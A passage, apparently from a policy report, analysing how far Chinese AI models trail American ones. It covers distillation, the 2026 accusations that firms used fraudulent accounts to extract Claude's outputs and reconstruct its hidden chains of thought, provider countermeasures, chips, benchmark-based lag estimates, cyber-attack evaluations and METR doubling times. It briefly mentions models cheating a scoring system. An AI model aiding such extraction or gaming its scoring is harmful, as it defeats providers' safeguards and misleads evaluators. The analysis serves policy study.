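In distillation, a company sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. An outsider usually gets only the teacher's text, but a company that owns the teacher can also see the probability it gave each possible next word, which gives the student more information than the chosen word alone.

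DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models that other companies had published, using the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The table uses results from Guo and colleagues to compare three of these models with R1, GPT-4o and a model trained only by reinforcement learning. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
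|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model learned more from R1's answers than from its own trial and error, although distillation needs much less computing power. The smallest model beat GPT-4o easily at mathematics but did little better than guessing on the science questions, where a guess is right 25% of the time. A written solution displays every step of a calculation, so a student can learn the habit of working that way. It teaches only the facts that happen to come up, and a small model has less room to store them. (The two smallest students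 also started out as mathematics models, which exaggerates the contrast.)

Distillation also works less well for long tasks, such as repairing a large program. A student trained only on the teacher's successful attempts will make mistakes and end up in situations that none of the examples covered. One remedy is to have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. This is especially useful for work such as essays, where no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

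A follower that trains its model to imitate the leader's, a method called distillation, can get close to the leader cheaply but rarely overtakes it without other methods. Guo and colleagues conclude that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third parties to get around its restrictions. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

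According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, a way to reconstruct the chains of thought that Anthropic keeps hidden. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is less clear how much the exchanges helped the companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it prepared for R1, so they look too few to account for a whole model. MiniMax's 13 million could have made a much larger difference. Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, and the companies may have taken more from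 other American models.

The September statement by NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has made their work significantly faster and cheaper. Their summary gives no figure for the time saved, the number that matters most to a leader trying to keep its rival behind.

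One of the agencies' examples suggests that the saving varies. They say that Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was already among the world's best models in July. So Moonshot could have used that data only in the last weeks of training, to refine a model it had already mostly built.

According to The Korea Times, Beijing rejected the claims as "unfounded accusations" and said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wants a monopoly. Many AI companies do use distillation, and the American companies agree that distilling one's own models is normal. They object to the use of false accounts and the breach of their terms of use. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the allegations contested but thought they already held a strategic lesson for Washington, which has concentrated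 on controlling the inputs to AI, especially chips, and may now have to treat model outputs as a transfer of technology too.

Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale, since two companies and three agencies describe similar methods. The stronger claim, that the Chinese companies could not have built good models otherwise, is unproven. All of the accusers have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for instance, uses the episode to argue for tighter export controls.

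### Defences against distillation

Anthropic responded in February with software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It also tightened its checks on educational and start-up accounts and began sharing evidence with other companies. The security agencies want companies to go further and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), companies could vary the style of their answers, show less reasoning, or switch a suspect to a weaker model without telling them.

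These measures could harm honest customers, because the resellers that supply Chinese companies mix distillation with ordinary traffic. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. A company that sets its filters tightly will secretly give some paying customers worse answers, but loosening them will let much of the copying through.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, says Anthropic strengthened its defences again in October. It also cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling now that American companies conceal their models' chains of thought. If that is right, the defences are having some effect. The surest defence is to keep a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then the company gives up the revenue.

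### People and stolen files

Engineers who change jobs take skills with them that nobody has written down. They also know which experiments failed, and that knowledge could have spared DeepSeek its failed work on tree search. Their new employer still has to provide the chips, data and colleagues.

Qian argues that few such people go to China. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much, and a shortage of computing power gives researchers less freedom to test their ideas. But one well-informed person can bring an important method to China, so the small number who go is only partly reassuring. The returnees include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu.

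A leader can narrow this channel by paying well and telling each employee only what they need to know, though secrecy inside a company slows its research. Excluding Chinese researchers would be worse, because they make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States.

Stolen code shows how a company trains its models, but the thief still needs data and chips to use it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He had been secretly working with technology companies in China.

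A thief who steals a model's parameters can run and alter the finished model immediately. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which would fit on a portable hard drive at one byte each. Guo and colleagues give instructions for running the model on 16 chips, whereas DeepSeek used 512 at a time for its reinforcement learning. The thief would still have to work out how to build the next model. Companies can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the parameters, letting few people handle them and capping how much data can leave the building.

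### What copying cannot supply

None of these channels provides advanced chips. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, the H800, which DeepSeek used for R1. The United States banned the H800 a year after the first ban, and has since relaxed some limits and tightened others.

Chinese companies got around these rules by renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In autumn 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that data centres in the region now have spare computing power and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases. If the report about Zhipu is right, the rules slowed at least one company that had shown no sign of giving up.

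China's own chips can partly substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the manufacturers, Nvidia's Rubin can do up to 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model, and moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips, if it could manufacture enough.

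A shortage of chips also limits experiments. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. It saw gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A company that had enough chips only for the small experiments might have concluded that the idea did not work. The successful run for R1-Zero required the model to generate more than five million answers.

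Engineers also acquire tacit skill by running such experiments, such as recognising whether a model is improving or has found a way to cheat the scoring. Published papers pass on some of this, but a team with few chips gets less practice. This disadvantage may be growing as post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, takes up more computing power. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. Post-training also depends on specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still at an early stage.

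Anthropic argues that export controls also hinder distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to extract and use outputs at scale. This is partly true, but DeepSeek's experiments show that distillation needs far less computing power than reinforcement learning, so a shortage of chips makes copying more attractive relative to original research.

### Fighter jets and software

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A fighter aircraft has so many interacting parts that small errors in one can ruin the performance of others. Avoiding those errors takes experience that is spread across whole organisations, so stolen blueprints are of limited use. They contrast Germany's quick response to HMS *Dreadnought* with China's long struggle to match the American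 F-22 fighter. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and at first relied on Russian engines.

AI models are easier to copy than aircraft in several ways. A copied file works exactly as well as the original, and a program can check a mathematical answer in moments, whereas a new jet engine takes years of testing. The leader also sells access to its models, so a follower can query them millions of times. The follower may even use them to help develop its own models, which it couldn't do with an aircraft. The American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software.

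Gilli and Gilli's argument fits chips much better than models. A modern AI chip depends on extremely precise machines and on factories with decades of experience, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia despite a strong reason to catch up. This would explain why Chinese companies have stayed close in models but lag badly in the hardware that runs them.

Models could become harder to copy if American companies kept the best ones for their own use, because Chinese engineers would then have to rely on published research, recruits and spies, much as the builders of the J-20 did.

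## How long copying takes

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from about one to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag.

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the score of the follower's best model on some test and look up when the leader first reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of capability. In Epoch AI's data, the first American model to pass that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it was released.

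A gap in points compares the two countries' best models on a single date. When Kimi K3 came out, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about five points higher. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining five points takes 4.4 months, the same as the measured lag, but the two methods often give different results.

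Estimates of the gap disagree most when it is expressed as a percentage. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. The ratings work like chess ratings, and the 1.7% lead was about 23 points, which means winning about 53% of the votes between the two. If the website had added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would have stayed the same, but the lead would have shrunk to about 1%. According to Epoch AI, the American lead has never fallen below four months since 2023.

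The percentage gap between two models also depends on how hard the test is. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Strong models all score near the top of a test that is easy for them, which makes a follower look closer than it is.

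### How the ECI works

The ECI deals with this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. The writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has one capability number. Each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

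1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

For example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a test with a difficulty of 150. If the slope is 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73% on the same test. Epoch AI chooses the numbers that best fit all the results it has collected, and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they did not take the same tests.

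The main weakness is that a single score cannot show that a model is strong in some subjects and weak in others. Scores also change as new results come in. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary 155.5 for Kimi K3 in July, nearly two points below Epoch AI's September figure.

### Seven months, four months or six

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, ignoring differences of up to one point. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The newest models in the analysis are from December 2025.

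The table applies the same idea to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, without the one-point allowance. It lists each Chinese model that set a new Chinese record between late January and the end of July. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's dates and scores and are not Epoch AI's own estimates.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model with a higher score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
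| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.8 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

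After each release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. It averaged about six months across all days in this period, a little less than the average since 2023, but it did not shrink steadily.

Epoch AI also measures the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. It found an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

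An open-weight lag can differ from a Chinese lag, even though almost all leading Chinese models are open, because some open models are American. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched a model that OpenAI had released only two months earlier. This shortens the average open-weight lag but does not measure how far behind China is. Epoch AI's rule for deciding when two models are level also shortens its 2026 estimate.

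### Why an eight-point gap became a four-month lag

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average eight points behind the best closed one. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points should take almost seven months, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI repeatedly draws a new random sample of its test results and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if that model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

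Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on how small a gap in scores counts as a tie. It had 151.6 points in the scores Epoch AI used for this analysis. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so if any higher score counts as a lead, Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May 2026. But GPT-5.2 Pro, the best closed model from December until early February, was less than three points ahead of Kimi K2.6. If a gap that small counts as a tie, the lag starts on 5 February, when the next model set a record, and falls to 3.7 months.

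The 5% rule is reasonable for asking whether an open model might have caught up, but it makes lags look shorter when scores are uncertain. If a model has few test results, its score has a wide margin of error, so it can count as matching more of its rivals. The six-month figure is better for estimating how long a follower takes to catch up.

Uneven releases can account for the remaining month. The American record rises by 14 points a year overall, but it stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. In the table above, Qwen 3.6 Plus fell just short of GPT-5's score of 150, so its lag is counted from August 2025. GLM-5.1, released a week later, scored only 1.5 points higher, but that put it above GPT-5 and cut the lag by more than three months.

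A small correction to a score can have the same effect. In the data from spring 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 points, just under GPT-5, and would have been eight months behind. By September, Epoch AI had raised its score by 0.9 points, and its lag at release had fallen to 4.6 months. A change of a few months in the lag from one model to another may therefore mean very little.

Scaling01 handles the jumps by reporting a range. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Scaling01 also fitted a straight line to each country's records, and the lines were 6.1 months apart. A fitted line is less sensitive to the date of any one release, but it takes longer to show a real change of pace.

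### One model, six estimates

The choice of test affects the estimated lag even more than the method of matching does. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose to publish suggested two months. The table lists these and other estimates for the model, which came out in late April 2026.

Two of the estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers only hacking skills. Another comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb that applies the matching method to Artificial Analysis's index. The ECI estimate was calculated from Epoch AI's September scores using strict matching.

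| Measure | Closest American model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
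| ECI | Slightly below GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, giving the five subjects equal weight. It committed to these tests before it saw the results. Like Epoch AI, it estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

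The ECI gives almost the same estimate as CAISI for this model, and CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own published results. These checks matter because CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, which might be a reason to distrust it. The eight-month lag applies to DeepSeek rather than to China as a whole. Kimi K2.6, released a few days earlier, had a higher ECI score and was only about five months behind.

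Artificial Analysis's index also produces much shorter lags for other Chinese models. Scaling01 used it to put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. According to scaling01, tests of short programming problems and of agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) make up 58% of the index, which doesn't account for how hard each test is. Scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. A company choosing a model may care more about usefulness than general capability, but the ECI and CAISI's tests are more relevant for judging how soon a rival could match a breakthrough.

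### The lag in hacking skills

In hacking, the lag between closed and open-weight models has been getting shorter. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

In AISI's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was further behind Claude models on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer long tests like this one and treats them as weaker evidence.

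The American government got similar results for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of about four months. Over all subjects, it rates the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

AISI warned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so these results do not mean that Chinese companies will soon match the latest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an early indication. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the program on an average of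 20, while Kimi K3 never did. A country can therefore be a few months behind in general and further behind in the skill that worries its rival most.

### Looking back and looking forward

The lags above all measure the age of the American result that China has now matched. Scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to match the newest American model.

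A sudden American advance shows up immediately in a points gap but not in a backward-looking lag. Scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Chinese models still matched the same 2025 American models, so the backward-looking lag did not change. The lag will reflect the jump only if Chinese companies take unusually long to reach 161.

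By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a plausible range of nearly nine to 14 months. Trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone gave about nine months. These forecasts depend on a few models and an estimated score for Mythos. Kimi K3's score later increased, which would probably bring the date forward.

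This forward-looking lag is the relevant one for Branwen's question about what a leader would do with its lead, because it sets how long the leader has to carry out a plan. If scaling01 is roughly right, the United States could have had about ten months to use Mythos, twice what a five-month lag suggests. Ten months is close to the shorter of Branwen's two assumptions, but the estimate applies only to an advance as large as Mythos.

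### What public scores leave out

Lags based on public tests are probably too short, because companies can train their models for well-known tests, and Chinese companies seem to do this more. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions the developers have not seen. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, a private test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 42% and Opus 4.8 61%. It found GLM-5.2 clearly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

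Testers can also underestimate a follower's model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu recommended. AISI acknowledges that it did not tune its set-up to maximise open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimates them.

A different problem is that companies have models they have not released. The lag between the companies' internal models is

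public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back.

Suppose the public lag is six months. If the American company waited three months to release its finished model and the Chinese company waited one, the actual lag was eight months. If both waited equally long, the actual lag was also six months.

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 notes that it may not have been the final one. Scaling01 also guesses that American companies' longer safety testing could add a month to the lag. The Chinese company Zhipu also delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because people might use it for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nobody outside these companies knows how long they usually wait, so we cannot confidently correct the public figures. If American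 companies wait longer because their models are more dangerous, the public lag will increasingly understate the real one.

Matching a test score is also easier than matching a country's ability to use AI at large scale. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. Even at those lower prices, China would need enough chips to run millions of tasks at once. If the United States has sixteen times China's computing power, and both run equally demanding models, the United States can run sixteen times as many copies. China's lag in large-scale use could therefore be much longer than its lag in test scores.

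### The readings from autumn 2026

By late November, several reports suggested that China was falling further behind. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and an estimate Mozilla published in September that put open-weight models three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies make distillation harder.

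The scores on Artificial Analysis's index seem to support this, but the company changed its tests between the summer and late November, so we cannot subtract the earlier American lead from the later one to see how much ground China lost. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 had 63 points, three more than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. By late November the American lead was 18 points. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had only 47 points, 13 fewer than Kimi K3 had in the summer. Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse, so most of the drop must come from the new tests.

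Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is within the range of lags Chinese models had already shown earlier in the year, so it is not good evidence of a new trend. The nine-month figure is a guess about what might happen, and Tom's Hardware gives no calculation for it. About six months remains the best estimate of the lag in general capability for 2026, though private tests and unreleased models are reasons to suspect the true lag is somewhat longer.

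### How fast industrial secrets leak

Six months is short by the standards of older industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. Information spread through suppliers and customers, when employees changed jobs, and when competitors took products apart.

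A company that knows how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that imitation took, on average, about 70% of the time and 65% of the money spent on the original. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as developing the original.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Mansfield followed individual products, whereas the ECI measures general progress, and a Chinese company can reach an American model's score without copying the model. Still, if an American company takes a year to develop a model and an imitator needs 70% as long, as in Mansfield's study, an imitator that started on the day of release would finish more than eight months later. Chinese companies have often caught up sooner than that, so they had probably done much of the work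 before they saw the American result. DeepSeek, for example, had done much of its work on reinforcement learning before OpenAI previewed o1.

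## What doubling times change

A six-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. If models barely changed in half a year, China could match a six-month-old American model and be almost level. When progress is faster, the same lag leaves China further behind the newest American model.

How far ahead depends on the doubling time, which is how long some measure of capability takes to double. If both countries progress at the same rate,

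leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lag / doubling time).

The follower's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a measure of capability doubles every seven months, that lag makes the leader twice as capable as the follower on that measure. If it doubles every four months, the leader is about 3.4 times as capable, and if it doubles every 89 days, about 5.3 times.

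| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 8.4 times |

### A bigger lead but the same wait

Suppose the best American model can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and the best Chinese model can complete four-hour tasks. Both figures double every four months, so the lag is four months. A year later, the American model can do 64-hour tasks and the Chinese one 32-hour tasks. The ratio is still two, but the gap has grown from four hours to 32. Even so, the best Chinese model reached the original eight-hour level after four months.

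Faster doubling therefore makes a lead look larger without making the follower wait longer to match it. This could discourage a follower. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state's chance of catching up depends on how many discoveries behind it is. If each doubling counts as one discovery, a follower with a seven-month lag is one discovery behind when capability doubles every seven months, and two behind when it doubles every three and a half. In the earlier example, being two discoveries behind instead of one cut the follower's chance of ever catching up from 69% to 48%.

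When capability doubles faster, a follower that pauses falls further behind. If a follower that is seven months behind pauses for six months, its lag grows to 13 months. With a seven-month doubling time, the leader goes from 2 times as capable as the follower to 3.6 times. With a four-month doubling time, it goes from 3.4 times to 9.5 times. Faster doubling also gives a follower that fears some future capability less time to prepare. If that capability is three doublings away, the leader will have it in 12 months at the faster rate and in 21 months at the slower one.

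The case for hurrying seems stronger as long as the lag stays near six months. A customer choosing between two models may care about the ratio, but a government worried about its security also cares about when it will have the capability itself, and faster doubling does not delay that date.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted doubling times come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

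The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists the horizons of some well-known models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

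Over the long run, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. Since 2024 the doubling time has been 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports four months.

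The fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, attributes the pace to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies find it harder to keep increasing that share.

The time horizons of individual models are very uncertain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about five to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long a person would need for them.

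Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

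Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the results METR published on 20 November 2026 as evidence of rapid progress that is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. They also added tasks that require judgment. When they asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

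### Why task length is not power

Doubling the length of the tasks a country's AI can do does not double the country's strength. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task automatically. No task involves competing or coordinating with other AI agents, few require the model to save a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Armies face enemies who react, limited ammunition and mistakes that kill people, and companies face competitors, budgets and customers who leave.

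A doubling of the time horizon also reflects a different gain in ability depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

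The value of a longer horizon depends on the job. If an engineer can split an eight-hour job in half and check the first part before starting the second, a model with a four-hour horizon may do almost as well as one with an eight-hour horizon. But if an attack on a computer network has to run for 20 hours without help, a model that can finish it may be far more useful than one that fails halfway.

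Results from inside AI companies are much weaker than METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

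The same progress looks less dramatic on the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, the top score rises by a steady 14 points a year, so a six-month lag is always a gap of about seven points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and a seven-point gap means the leader's horizon is about 2.6 times as long as the follower's.

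The same lead can therefore look stable when measured in points and ever larger when measured in hours. An American official who wanted to discourage China would choose the graph in hours, while a Chinese official asking for a bigger budget could use the graph in points to argue that China was keeping up.

### When only the leader speeds up

If AI speeds up research only in the leading country, the lag grows. Suppose the leader starts to progress twice as fast while the follower continues at its old pace. In 12 months, the leader makes as much progress as the follower would in 24, which adds 12 months to its lead, measured at the follower's pace. If the leader was six months ahead at the start, the follower now needs 18 months to reach the leader's newest level.

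The table starts from a six-month lag and shows the position after a year. Most published estimates of the lag would show a much smaller change because they are backward-looking.

| Leader's speed compared with the follower's | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's newest level | Age of the result the follower has just matched |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 times | 10.8 months | 7.7 months |
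| 2 times | 18 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 30 months | 10 months |

The American lead is usually measured by how long ago the best American model was as good as China's best is now. If the United States moved three times as fast for a year while China kept its old pace, that measure would rise only from six months to ten. China would then need two and a half years at its old pace to match the newest American model.

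### Is AI already speeding up American research?

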